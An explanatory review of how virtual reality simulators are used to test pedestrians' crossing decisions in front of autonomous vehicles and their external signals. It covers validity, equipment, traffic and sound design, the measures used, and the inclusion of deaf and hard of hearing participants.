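# Virtual reality as a test bed for pedestrians and autonomous vehicles: validity, limits and accessibility for disabled participants

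## Why pedestrian encounters with autonomous vehicles are tested in virtual reality

Autonomous vehicles (AVs) drive themselves, so a pedestrian who meets one has no driver to make eye contact with. To study how people cross in front of AVs, researchers often use a simulated street, where a participant wearing a virtual reality headset walks up to a kerb and responds to virtual cars. Most of these studies also test lights, messages or sounds on the outside of the car that might replace some of the driver's communication with pedestrians.

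In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) describe a virtual reality trial in which the participant stands on a platform that turns steps into movement through the scene. The participant starts a few metres back from a two-lane city street and walks to the edge of the road. Traffic passes at 40 to 50 km/h. Nine of the ten vehicles in the near lane have a human figure at the wheel. The tenth has nobody inside and a round cyan light at the top of its windscreen. As this car slows, a strip of light low on its bumper pulses once a second, then once every two seconds, and stays lit when the car has stopped. The participant decides whether and when to step out. Software logs the time between the start of the braking and the first step into the road, and an eye tracker in the headset logs where the participant looks. On other trials the strip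 stays dark, a display on the grille adds a word or a symbol, or the car speaks.

### What disappears with the driver

Pedestrians deciding whether to cross rely partly on a vehicle's speed, its path and any drift to one side, which researchers call implicit cues. They also look to the driver for eye contact, a wave or a nod. Birmingham City University lists both kinds of cue in the description of its project on deaf and hard of hearing pedestrians, and attributes many collisions to a failure to judge from a vehicle's movement what it is about to do. An AV still provides the implicit cues, but not a driver's glances and gestures. If someone is sitting in the front seat, their nod doesn't indicate what the vehicle will do, because they are not driving.

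It is unclear how much pedestrians lose when they can no longer rely on a driver's cues. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in a summary of lessons from research, recommends replacing those cues with signals on the vehicle, because pedestrians and cyclists currently rely more on the driver than on the vehicle's own signals. But *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) starts from the finding that people decide mostly by the vehicle's movement. In one experiment it reviews, by Chen and colleagues, participants tended to judge the gap between vehicles as they always had, even when the vehicles were autonomous and carried displays. The two positions are compatible, since the Department compares the driver's cues with the vehicle's signals and doesn't consider movement. If pedestrians rely mostly on movement, though,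 a light on the bumper replaces the smaller part of the information they use. A simulator that renders braking badly could then make the light look more useful than it would be on a street.

Deaf and hard of hearing pedestrians may lose more than others when cars have no driver. Xu and colleagues cite a field study in which Pecchini and Giuliani watched deaf and hard of hearing people cross among human-driven traffic. The pedestrians deliberately sought eye contact with drivers and used hand gestures to get them to slow down or stop.

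### Kinds of external signal

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of a vehicle that shows or tells other road users what the vehicle is doing or about to do. The idea goes back at least to Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent the company applied for in December 2013. It covers a car that detects a person about to cross, works out whether to stop or slow down, and then announces its response through a sign, lights or a loudspeaker. According to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018), Ford had a blinking screen above the windscreen, Drive.ai ran robotaxis in Dallas with English text on their sides, and Uber was exploring lights, sounds and projections. Waymo, which grew out of Google's own project, had fitted no special signals and was working instead on software to cope with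 unpredictable pedestrians.

Xu and colleagues sort the visual designs into six kinds and the audible ones into speech and non-speech sounds. The table lists the versions they showed or played to participants, except for the non-speech sounds, which come from earlier work they review.

| Kind of eHMI | How it signals that the car is giving way |
|---|---|
| Abstract light | A light bar on the bumper starts to pulse |
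| Text | A display changes from "DRIVING" to "YIELDING", then to "STOPPED" |
| Symbol | A pedestrian figure appears on the display |
| Road projection | The car throws a rectangle of arrows up to 10 m ahead, and its end marks the stopping line |
| Face | A straight mouth on the bumper turns into a smile |
| Awareness light | A cyan square at the foot of the windscreen points at the pedestrian and follows them across |
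| Speech | A recorded voice announces that the car is slowing, then that it has stopped |
| Non-speech sound | A bell, jingle, hum or drone |

None of these signals is clear to everyone. In a video study by Dey and colleagues, many participants heard a bell as a calm, friendly invitation, while others heard it as a warning.

Designers also have to choose whether a car's message should report what the car has done ("stopped") or advise the pedestrian what to do ("safe to cross"). The deaf and hard of hearing people, researchers and designers in Xu and colleagues' focus groups wanted reports only, partly because of who would be liable if the advice turned out wrong. In some of the studies that Tran and colleagues review, participants worried that a car projecting a zebra crossing onto the road might not have taken account of vehicles in the next lane.

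### Driverless cars on the road in 2026

Driverless cars are now part of ordinary traffic in a number of American cities. Waymo was in 14 cities at the start of September, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week. In November the state ordered Waymo off its freeways after what the company called "construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026), but the order does not cover the city streets where people cross. Real cars use plainer outward signals than those tested in the laboratory. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes a display on the roof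 dome of Waymo's Jaguars that shows shifting grey and white rectangles when the car is about to yield and a yellow figure when somebody is crossing. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed a rule on cyan lamps for self-driving cars. The rule would allow four to eight steady lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), and Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, stresses that no manufacturer would have to fit them. Mercedes is the first company in Germany with permission to test turquoise lights for automated driving, according to Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie*. A steady lamp shows that the car is driving itself, but not whether it is about to stop. Every AV in Xu and colleagues' experiment had such a lamp on its windscreen, and the experiment tested what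 to add to it.

### Reasons for using a simulator

Safety is the most obvious reason. Xu and colleagues recorded 512 crossings without a collision, and any collision would have been with a virtual vehicle. Tran and colleagues add two practical obstacles to testing on real roads. A working prototype takes a lot of time and money to build, and regulations have required a test driver on board who can intervene, which undermines a study of driverless cars.

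Control matters at least as much. On a real street no two approaches are alike, because the driver may brake a little later, the sun may move, or a van may get in the way. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same approach as often as they like and change only the car's signal. In the condition without visual signals, Xu and colleagues left the strip and the display on the car but switched them off, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the signal and not from the look of the bumper. Other laboratories can in principle rerun the same simulation, although Tran and colleagues found that few published studies had released their source code.

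A simulator can also show things that nobody has built, such as a new display or a road surface with signals in it. This argument has changed since the field began, because a researcher in San Diego, for example, can now watch people cross in front of real driverless cars. But the researcher cannot make a passing robotaxi display a smile to one pedestrian and text to the next. Comparing signals still requires a simulator or a test vehicle that the researcher fully controls.

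Apart from plain screens, most of the discussion concerns two kinds of equipment, headsets and CAVEs. A headset, or head-mounted display, shows the virtual street to each eye and shifts the view as the head turns. A CAVE is a room whose walls are screens showing the street. Participants in a CAVE can still see their own hands and feet, whereas in a headset they see a body only if the software draws one. Researchers use "immersion" for how completely the equipment surrounds the user and "presence" for the user's own sense of being there. Tran and colleagues attribute the growing use of headsets to high immersion, better ergonomics and performance, and falling prices.

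The simulator protects participants from real cars, but its most obvious weakness is that people who know they can't be hurt are more inclined to take risks. There is also evidence that they misjudge virtual speeds.

### Growth of the method

Schneider and Bengler (2020), in *Virtually the same?*, gathered 87 studies from the preceding decade that used virtual traffic to investigate pedestrians of any kind. Many of these studies involved no autonomous vehicles. The number of such studies doubled between 2014 and 2015, and about two thirds of the tasks were about crossing a street.

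Work on AVs came later and grew fast. A 2019 review by Colley and colleagues identified seven publications and preprints that used virtual reality to study how AVs communicate with the people around them. Tran and colleagues searched four databases in November 2020 and selected 31 studies from 431 results. The two reviews used different inclusion criteria, so the increase from seven to 31 somewhat overstates the growth. But the later search went back to 2010, and nearly all of the 31 studies date from 2017 or later.

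The 31 studies are also very similar. All used headsets, 22 of them the HTC Vive. Visual eHMIs appeared in 23 studies, audible ones in nine, and a haptic (touch-based) one in one. In 29 studies, the participant encountered one vehicle at a time with no other pedestrians involved, and 29 studies were set in full daylight. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, because any behaviour specific to a lone pedestrian facing one vehicle in daylight would appear in nearly all of them.

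### Absolute, relative and ecological validity

Whether any of this holds on a real road is a question of validity, a term with several meanings that are easy to confuse.

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as a real road. For example, Tran and colleagues cite work in which people's average walking speed in the virtual street matched real-world norms. A headset that has absolute validity for walking speed can still make people misjudge how fast cars are moving.

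Relative validity is a weaker requirement than absolute validity. It holds when an effect has the same direction, or several conditions have the same order, as on the real road. In Xu and colleagues' virtual street, people took their first step about 0.7 seconds earlier on average when the car showed the pulsing strip than when it showed no visual signal. Suppose the strip also got people moving sooner on a real street, but only by 0.3 seconds. The finding would then have relative but not absolute validity. That would be enough for a manufacturer choosing between two displays, but not for an engineer who needs to know how many seconds a car should allow for somebody to start walking.

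Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting and task resemble what people do in ordinary life. In eight of the 31 studies, participants said when they would cross or pressed a button on a controller, and in the other 23 they crossed the virtual street. Walking is closer to everyday behaviour than pressing a button, so it has more ecological validity, regardless of the times measured with each method.

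Tran and colleagues say simulators have "acceptable ecological validity". Schneider and Bengler are more cautious, reporting that few thorough studies support applying simulator results to real traffic. At least in 2020, researchers were creating virtual crossings much faster than they were validating them.

### Who takes part

The phrase deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) covers people with any degree of hearing loss, from mild loss in one ear to profound deafness. It includes people whose first language is a sign language, such as British Sign Language (BSL), which has its own grammar and vocabulary. The UK studies grade the loss in decibels (dB), according to how loud a sound must be before the person hears it. Xu and colleagues take their bands from the National Health Service:

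| Hearing loss | Range |
|---|---|
| Mild | 21–40 dB |
| Moderate | 41–70 dB |
| Severe | 71–95 dB |
| Profound | above 95 dB |

Hearing is graded separately for each ear, and a threshold below 20 dB counts as normal. Hearing can vary widely within a group of deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. One of Xu and colleagues' participants had mild loss in the left ear and normal hearing in the right, while another was profoundly deaf in both ears and preferred to communicate in British Sign Language. An average across the group may describe neither participant.

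Disabled people have rarely taken part in this research. Tran and colleagues note that only one of their 31 studies included people with visual impairments. Outside virtual reality, Xu and colleagues found a design project with a wheelchair user and an online video survey that included people with intellectual disabilities. Their own virtual reality experiment is the first in this field to include deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people, who made up 16 of its 32 participants. They cite a World Health Organization figure of 430 million DHH people worldwide.

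People rely on hearing to notice cars they are not looking at and to judge where those cars are coming from, so leaving deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) participants out of eHMI tests matters even though most eHMIs are visual. Hearing aids do not reliably restore this ability and can even make it worse. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Gür and colleagues in which almost half of the DHH teenagers had been in a traffic accident, a much higher rate than among hearing teenagers. A pedestrian who has to find every vehicle by eye has less attention left for an eHMI's message, and a test with only hearing participants cannot show whether such a pedestrian would still notice and understand it.

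## Building the virtual street

A researcher building a virtual crossing has to choose the display, how participants move, the traffic, the sound and the instructions. Each choice can change how people cross, regardless of the signal the car shows, and many bad choices can be detected in the data.

### Headset or CAVE

A headset surrounds the participant with the street but shows only part of it at a time. The Varjo XR-4 used in Xu and colleagues' trial covers 120 degrees horizontally and 105 vertically. A CAVE restricts peripheral vision less, though some have no screen behind the participant or overhead. It also fills a room and costs much more, as Maruhn (2022) notes in the Munich doctoral thesis *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators*.

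Resolution matters because pedestrians decide whether to cross while cars are still tens of metres away, and a low-resolution display shows those cars as only a few pixels. In 2003, Simpson and colleagues studied young pedestrians using a headset that gave each eye 640 by 480 pixels. The Varjo has 3840 by 3744, about 47 times as many.

People underestimate distances in virtual reality, an effect known as distance compression. Maruhn reports that newer headsets reduce it but don't remove it. Showing each eye a slightly different picture helps mainly with near objects, so the picture itself needs shadows and other depth cues to convey the distance of a car 30 m away. It is hard to predict how distance compression affects crossing decisions, because the approaching car looks nearer than it is, which should make people more cautious, but so does the far kerb, which should make them bolder.

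To compare the two displays, German and French researchers had 90 people in three age groups cross a two-lane road in both a CAVE and a headset, with cars approaching at a constant 40 or 60 km/h and one to five seconds apart. According to *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, the German Research Foundation's summary of the project, participants accepted more gaps in the headset and started walking earlier. Starting earlier did not make up for the short gaps, so they had less time to spare and more virtual collisions. The difference was clearest in the youngest group, who were twelve.

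Mallaro (2018), in *A Comparison of Head-Mounted Displays vs. Large-Screen Displays*, put 16 students in a CAVE and another 16 in an HTC Vive headset. Each crossed a one-lane road 20 times, with 2.5 to 5 seconds between cars. The headset group took slightly smaller gaps, averaging 4.44 seconds against 4.63 for the CAVE group. But they stepped out sooner after the first car had passed (0.65 seconds against 0.97) and crossed in about a tenth of a second less. They reached the other side with 1.75 seconds to spare, against 1.54 for the CAVE group, although this last difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

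In both experiments, people in a headset took shorter gaps and started sooner. The safety results differ, perhaps because the experiments offered different gaps. Mallaro offered no gaps below 2.5 seconds, which is almost long enough for a brisk walker to cross, while the German-French experiment included gaps of one second, which are far too short. Mallaro's groups also differed in more than their display, as ten of the 16 people in the headset group were men, compared with six in the CAVE group. The German-French team avoided this problem by testing everyone in both displays.

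In the German-French team's second experiment, participants stepped forward but did not cross, and they accepted fewer gaps in the headset than in the CAVE. Headsets therefore don't always make people bolder, and researchers can't correct headset results by a fixed amount to make them comparable with CAVE results.

### Giving the participant a body

Mallaro suggests that people in a headset may take more risks than people in a CAVE because they see no body that a car could hit. If so, showing them a virtual body, or avatar, should make them more careful.

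Maruhn tested this with 29 people on a single-lane road, where cars passed at 30 km/h. Each participant crossed without an avatar, with an avatar that followed their feet, hips and hands, and with one that also reproduced their finger movements. They accepted smaller gaps with an avatar than without one. Finger tracking made the virtual body feel more like their own but did not change how they crossed. Mallaro's explanation may still be right for the CAVE, where participants see their own legs rather than an avatar's. Xu and colleagues did not use an avatar, and adding one to make headset users more careful may have the opposite effect.

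Participants in all three of Maruhn's conditions had many virtual collisions, so some were probably treating the cars as harmless or misjudging them. It would be unwise to assume that they would accept the same gaps on a real street.

### Walking, stepping or pressing a button

Real walking comes closest to everyday crossing, but it needs space. A two-lane street is about 7 m wide, and an early Oculus headset could track its wearer only within an area of 2.4 by 2.4 m. Newer tracking systems cover up to 10 by 10 m, so the limit is now usually the size of the room. The French research institute IFSTTAR built a CAVE as a long corridor of ten screens so that people could walk up to 7 m.

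Software can make a smaller room seem larger by moving the scene further than the participant has walked. Maruhn cites work by Steinicke and colleagues in which people did not notice when the distance was increased by up to 22%. Researchers should expect participants to notice larger increases.

A treadmill removes the limit on distance but changes how people walk. Mallaro describes starting and keeping up a walk on a self-powered treadmill as somewhat effortful and unnatural. Xu and colleagues used a different machine, an omnidirectional platform called the Cyberith Virtualizer, but any delay it caused would be included in the time they logged before the first step into the road. Such a delay would matter little when comparing two lights, because it would affect both, but it would matter a lot to an engineer deciding how many seconds a car should wait. One way to check is to time the same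 people walking the same distance with and without the equipment. Morrongiello and colleagues did this with children and found that they walked more slowly in a headset.

The simplest options are a single step at the kerb or a press of a button. Researchers on real roads often have to use one of these because they can't let people walk in front of a moving car. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, examined how this substitution affects the results. They recruited 24 people aged 19 to 30 at ETH Zurich. Participants encountered one car at a time, and every car had a "self-driving" sign on its roof. In half of the trials, participants stepped forward at the first moment they would cross and stepped back at the last moment they would still cross. In the other half, they walked across, setting off at the last moment they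 found acceptable.

The outcome measured was the critical gap, the shortest gap a person will accept for crossing. When people actually crossed, their critical gap was more than twice as large and they rated themselves as more stressed. It made no significant difference whether the car yielded or whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road or a phone.

If the result holds generally, people who only step or point agree to gaps that they would not walk into, and studies that use these methods overstate pedestrians' willingness to cross. The experiment has several weaknesses, though, which make the size of the effect less certain than its direction. The room was only 4.1 m long, so Qi and Menozzi doubled every movement along the crossing, far beyond the 22% that goes unnoticed. The doubling should have let people cross in half the time and accept shorter gaps, yet they asked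 for longer ones. Moving at twice normal speed is strange, however, and may have made participants tense. Many also found the last acceptable moment hard to judge, and they rated neither method as very natural (6.5 out of 10 for stepping, 5.3 for crossing). Only 20 participants provided complete data on gaps, and 16 on stress.

Participants need practice whatever the method. Maruhn found that people accepted smaller gaps in the second and third blocks of trials than in the first. Mallaro gave participants one practice crossing, and Xu and colleagues gave them two on a street without any vehicles. That may be enough for them to learn to use the equipment, but it does not teach them how the virtual cars behave. A plot of the results by trial number would show whether people were still learning after the real trials began.

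### Traffic

How the traffic behaves determines what a study can measure. If the cars never yield, the study measures gap acceptance, the decision whether to cross between two successive vehicles. If they yield, it can measure how people respond to braking and signals. The table includes a second experiment from Xu's group, on background noise.

| Experiment | Speed | Time between cars | Do cars yield? |
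|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaro | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 2.5–5 s | No |
| German-French comparison (DFG) | 40 or 60 km/h | 1–5 s | No |
| Maruhn, avatars | 30 km/h | 1–6 s, increasing | No |
| Qi and Menozzi | Up to 31–37 km/h | One car at a time | In half of the trials |
| Xu's group, background noise | 40–50 km/h | 2.4–2.8 s | Yes, one car for each crossing |

*Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the spacing between vehicles matters. The experiment used a stream of 13 AVs in the near lane of a street 6.8 m wide. Its 36 participants, 11 of them deaf or hard of hearing, walked up to the kerb and crossed when they felt safe.

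At the middle of each range, cars travel at 45 km/h with a headway (the time between one car and the next) of 2.6 seconds. They cover 12.5 m every second, so they are about 32 m apart. The near lane is 3.4 m wide, and a person walking at 1.3 m/s needs 2.6 seconds to cross it. A participant who stepped out the instant one car had passed would leave the lane just as the next one arrived. Real people need time to step out, and Mallaro's headset group took 0.65 seconds to do so and 2.03 seconds to cross a single lane, or 2.68 seconds in total.

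Participants had to wait for a car to yield, which one of the AVs did when they stepped onto a strip of pavement beside the road. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a yielding car, but not which gaps they would accept. The lack of crashes in 432 crossings is also weak evidence that the signals are safe, because the layout gave people little reason to cross before a car had begun to slow.

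This design is sensible for a test of signals, but the same traffic would not work in a study of gap acceptance, because nearly everybody would refuse every gap. Gaps of ten seconds would also fail, because nearly everybody would accept them. A useful range has to include some gaps that almost nobody takes, some that almost everybody takes, and several in between.

Gap studies also benefit from using more than one vehicle speed. A three-second gap is 33 m long at 40 km/h and 50 m at 60 km/h. Someone who judges by distance will be more willing to cross in the second gap, although it leaves no more time. If all cars drive at one speed, distance and time rise together, and the researcher can't tell which one people used.

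Xu's group used a different mix of vehicles in each of its two experiments. The first mixed a single empty AV with human-driven cars. In the second, every car was an AV with a human figure in the driver's seat who took no part in the driving. Mixed traffic is closer to what pedestrians meet in 2026, and they have to work out which kind of car is coming, which they don't have to do when every car is an AV. Because the vehicle mix also differed, a contrast between the two experiments cannot be attributed to background noise alone.

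Neither street had a zebra crossing or traffic light. In Britain, where the experiments took place, drivers have to give way at a zebra crossing, so participants would have expected the car to stop whatever its display showed. On an unmarked road, they had to watch the vehicle. The results may therefore not apply to marked crossings, where a signal on the car might add very little.

Two cars drove past in the far lane at the start, and none followed. Xu and colleagues wanted participants to remember that traffic could come from the other side without letting it affect their decisions. Most participants in the first experiment checked that side as they crossed. But neither experiment can show whether a signal from the near car draws people's attention away from a moving car in the far lane.

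### Sound

Many virtual streets are too quiet. Xu and colleagues cite a review in which only 29% of eHMI studies included environmental noise, usually to add realism. They report the sound levels in their own noise experiment in unusual detail.

| Sound | Average level |
|---|---|
| Tyres at 50 km/h | 62 dB |
| Tyres at about 20 km/h | 50 dB |
| Vehicle alert sound, from 20 km/h down to a stop | About 64 dB |
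| Bell or spoken message | About 65 dB |
| Quiet street, with conversation and laughter | About 58 dB |
| Loud street, with a market and a building site | 70 dB |

The alert sound comes from an acoustic vehicle alerting system (AVAS), which quiet electric vehicles use at low speed so that pedestrians can hear them. Xu and colleagues used a recording from BMW. They kept the background well below 85 dB because louder sound can damage hearing. They also started each recording at a random point so that participants wouldn't become familiar with it.

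The researchers measured loudness with a sound meter in the middle of the headset and the virtual source 2 m away, because the software's volume setting doesn't show how loud a sound is at the ear. They describe this check only for the bell and the speech. It also represents a car that is already very close, and pedestrians want to know what a car is doing well before that. In the open air, sound from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. If the software imitates this, a voice of 65 dB at 2 m would be about 51 dB at 10 m, compared with street noise of 70 dB.

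The interviews suggest that this problem occurred. Seven participants said the speech was too quiet, and five of them could not hear it while the car was still some way off. A more thorough check would measure every sound inside the headset, with the car at several distances and the background noise playing. Without this check, a researcher may conclude that spoken messages don't help when in fact people couldn't hear them.

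Researchers also have to be clear about what the comparison condition contains. In the noise experiment, the "baseline" had no bell or speech, but it had the pulsing light, the text display and the AVAS, which came on only as the car slowed down. Twenty of the 36 participants said they could clearly hear the changing vehicle sounds. The experiment therefore measures what a bell or voice adds to a car that already signals in other ways, and a small difference would not mean that sound is useless to pedestrians.

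### What participants expect

In the first experiment by Xu's group, the researchers told participants that both human-driven cars and AVs might stop for them, but only the AV ever did. Nobody crossed in front of a human-driven car on any trial. This is not evidence that participants distrusted human drivers, because they never had the chance to cross in front of a human-driven car that had stopped.

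Each person made 16 crossings, and after a few of them an attentive participant could have worked out that the cyan lamp, which marked a car as driverless, also meant the car would stop. People who had learnt this could start preparing to cross even when the light strip stayed dark, which would make the strip look less useful than it is. If that happened, the strip's advantage should shrink over the session.

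The remedy is to let some human-driven cars stop and some AVs drive on. Mixing the outcomes takes more trials, but it gives people a reason to look at each car. Qi and Menozzi warned participants that the car would not always yield, and in half of the trials it braked only slightly and drove past. The researchers also told participants, falsely, that the driver sometimes controlled the car, and explained the deception afterwards. Nine of the 18 people who answered the final questions had realised that the car followed a programmed path. None thought this had affected their decisions.

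The wording of the task matters too. Xu and colleagues asked people to cross as they would in real life. Mallaro's participants had to cross when they thought they could reach the other side without being hit, and Qi and Menozzi's had to cross at the last moment they would dare to. The first instruction measures people's habits and the last measures the limit of what they tolerate, so a difference in seconds between such studies may come from the instruction alone.

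Participants' expectations about being hit can also influence the results. When Qi and Menozzi allowed collisions in a pilot with seven volunteers, six said the collisions were scary. Four tried to dodge the car so abruptly that they risked running into a wall or the experimenter. In the main experiment, the car vanished when it came within 5 m of the participant. This was safer, but people who notice that the car disappears may become bolder, and a count of zero collisions is then meaningless.

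### Cybersickness and the order of trials

Cybersickness is a reaction to virtual reality that resembles motion sickness. It can arise when the scene moves and the body does not, or when the picture lags behind head movements. Maruhn reports that it gets worse with time and that headsets seem to cause it more often than CAVEs, although some studies found no difference. Rates vary widely even with the same equipment. Using an HTC Vive, none of Mallaro's participants reported feeling sick in sessions of about half an hour, while Deb and colleagues lost 11.5% of theirs to cybersickness.

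Qi and Menozzi screened volunteers with a questionnaire on motion sickness and excluded those with high scores. None of the participants felt sick during about eight minutes of virtual reality. Screening spares people an unpleasant experience, but the result can't show how well the general public would tolerate the simulator. Researchers who screen should report how many people they excluded. They should also check whether dropouts cluster in one condition or age group, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

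Short sessions reduce sickness but leave less time for practice, so participants will usually still be learning during the test trials. Researchers deal with this by varying the order. Xu's group counterbalanced the conditions, giving them to different participants in different orders, and Mallaro shuffled the gaps in traffic. But in Maruhn's avatar experiment, the gaps always grew from one second to six. Participants who noticed this knew that waiting would bring a longer gap, so their choice may reflect their patience as much as their judgement of what was safe.

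Counterbalancing spreads learning evenly across the conditions but does not remove it. In the first experiment by Xu's group, four participants said they had to guess what the pulsing light meant. Anyone who had already seen the light with the word "SLOWING" no longer had to guess. The average for the light alone therefore mixes people who were guessing with people who had, in effect, read the explanation. To see how newcomers respond, the researcher would have to use only the first condition each person met. With 32 participants and eight conditions, that leaves about four people per condition.

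## Recording crossing decisions and gaze

Many times a second, a simulator's software records the time and the positions of the participant's head and every vehicle. If the headset has an eye tracker, the software also records the direction of gaze. Researchers compute all the behavioural measures, including crossing decisions, from these records, and sometimes use the same name for different calculations.

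The logging rate limits how precise a measure can be. Qi and Menozzi logged positions five times a second, so a car at 35 km/h moved almost 2 m between records. In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied people crossing in front of an AV in a shared space, an area without separate lanes for cars and pedestrians. They logged data 20 times a second, and the AV, approaching at 15 km/h, moved about 20 cm between records.

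Researchers also have to choose which part of the body marks the start of a crossing. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) found that tracking the head gave a starting time 98 milliseconds later than tracking the hips and feet. They corrected for this delay because they were comparing their simulators with a test track where a light barrier detected the leg. Without the correction, participants in the simulators would have seemed to start later than they did.

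### Gap acceptance

In a study of gap acceptance, each gap between two vehicles produces a yes or a no. People don't have a sharp limit, and someone who takes a gap of 3.5 seconds on one trial may refuse it on the next. Researchers therefore often fit a logistic model, an S-shaped curve for the probability that a person accepts a gap:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 × gap)))

The gap is in seconds, and the software fits b0 and b1 to the data. A larger b1 makes the curve rise more steeply. The critical gap is the one people accept half the time. The probability of accepting a gap is one half when b0 + b1 × gap equals zero, so the critical gap is −b0/b1.

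In an invented example, one group has b0 = −7 and b1 = 2, which gives a critical gap of 3.5 seconds. The model predicts that this group accepts 5% of two-second gaps, 27% of three-second gaps, 73% of four-second gaps and 95% of five-second gaps. A second group with b0 = −3.5 and b1 = 1 has the same critical gap but accepts 18% of two-second gaps. If the lane takes 2.4 seconds to cross, a two-second gap is too short, and the second group accepts it almost four times as often as the first. The critical gap alone does not show this difference, so a study should also report the steepness of the curve.

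Some studies instead report the average size of the gaps people accepted. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on automated trucks, lists a virtual reality experiment by Figueroa-Medina and colleagues in which 48 participants accepted a gap of 4.5 seconds on average, after watching about five gaps. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026) reports that accepted gaps were larger in rain, in fog and in front of bigger vehicles.

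This average depends on which gaps the researchers offer. Suppose the first invented group above sees gaps of one to five seconds equally often, each in a separate trial. Its average accepted gap is 4.3 seconds. If the researchers add gaps of six and seven seconds, the average rises to 5.4 seconds, although the participants are no more careful. Averages can therefore be compared within an experiment that offers everyone the same gaps, but much less reliably between experiments.

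The critical gap can also shift with waiting time and vehicle speed. In *Exploring pedestrian gap acceptance behaviour using immersive CAVE experiments*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to accept a gap the longer it was and the longer they had already waited. The simple formula has no term for waiting, so the critical gap it gives is an average over different waiting times. According to *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, when two vehicles are the same time away, more people cross in front of the faster one. Researchers can add terms for waiting time and speed to the formula.

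In continuous traffic, people usually reject several gaps before taking one. A cautious participant who rejects nine gaps contributes ten decisions, while a bold one who takes the first gap contributes one. If the analysis treats every decision as independent, the cautious participant counts ten times as much. Zhu et al. and Schneider et al. used models that account for repeated decisions by the same person.

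Qi and Menozzi also used the term "critical gap", but for the distance between the car's bumper and the participant at the last moment the participant would still cross. Their car slowed down as it approached, and a car takes 2.1 seconds to cover 20 m at 35 km/h but 7.2 seconds at 10 km/h. The distance more than doubled when people actually crossed, but −b0/b1 might not double.

### Starting time and safety margin

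Crossing initiation time is the time between the first vehicle passing and the pedestrian starting to cross. It is negative if the pedestrian starts before the vehicle has passed, which usually means that they decided to cross before the gap opened. It also depends on where they stand, because someone waiting a metre back from the kerb has to start sooner to reach the road at the same moment as someone waiting at the kerb.

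Starting time can also be measured only for gaps that people accept. Few people accept very short gaps, and those who do may be unusually quick or bold. The average starting time for two-second gaps may therefore come from a different group of people than the average for five-second gaps.

Feng and colleagues define crossing initiation time differently, as the time from the participant's first look at the AV, according to the eye tracker, to the start of crossing. Their participants met a single car, so there was no earlier vehicle to wait for. By this definition, a person who spots the car early and waits has a long crossing initiation time. Pooling the two kinds of value in a review would be a mistake because they measure different intervals.

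Post-encroachment time is the safety margin: the seconds left between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving there. For traffic at a constant speed,

post-encroachment time = gap − crossing initiation time − walking time

If a gap lasts 4 seconds and crossing takes 2.4 seconds, a pedestrian who starts 0.3 seconds late has a margin of 4 − 0.3 − 2.4 = 1.3 seconds. One who starts 0.2 seconds early has a margin of 4 + 0.2 − 2.4 = 1.8 seconds. A negative margin means a collision.

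If participants walk across, the log shows when they leave the vehicle's path and when the vehicle arrives. If they only take a step, the researchers have to assume a walking time. Schneider and colleagues timed each participant three times at a leisurely pace and three times at a rapid one, and used the average. Several participants said they would normally adjust their speed to make up for a short gap, so the calculated margins may be too small for the shortest gaps. If the pedestrian in the example hurried and crossed in 2 seconds, the margin would grow by 0.4 seconds.

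The mean margin also doesn't show how many crossings were dangerous. In Schneider and colleagues' CAVE, 11.5% of the accepted gaps would have ended in a collision. The mean also rises when people refuse more of the short gaps, even if they don't start sooner or walk faster.

*Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* (Zito, Cazzoli and colleagues, 2015) sorted decisions into categories instead. In the study, 18 younger and 18 older people stood in front of a projected street and stepped forward if they would cross a gap of one to seven seconds. The researchers used each person's walking speed to classify the decision as a safe crossing, a virtual crash or a missed opportunity, meaning that the person refused a gap long enough to cross. The older group had more virtual crashes and fewer missed opportunities, but the number of safe crossings did not differ significantly, so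 counting only safe crossings would have missed both differences. The missed-opportunity category has a weakness, because it includes sensible refusals of gaps that would have left only a tenth of a second to spare.

Some researchers adjust the gaps in traffic to each participant's walking speed, as in *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality* (2025). A lane 3.4 m wide takes 2.4 seconds to cross at 1.4 m/s and 3.8 seconds at 0.9 m/s, so a four-second gap that is easy for the faster walker is barely long enough for the slower one.

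Post-encroachment time is of little use when the car yields, because the car then reaches the crossing line only after setting off again, at a time set by the software.

### Step-in time and early steps

For yielding cars, Xu and colleagues measured step-in time, the time from when the car begins to slow to when the participant steps into the road. A short step-in time suggests that the participant quickly understood that the car was giving way. Step-in time averaged 7.10 seconds when the car showed no visual signal and 6.09 seconds when it showed the pulsing strip and a symbol.

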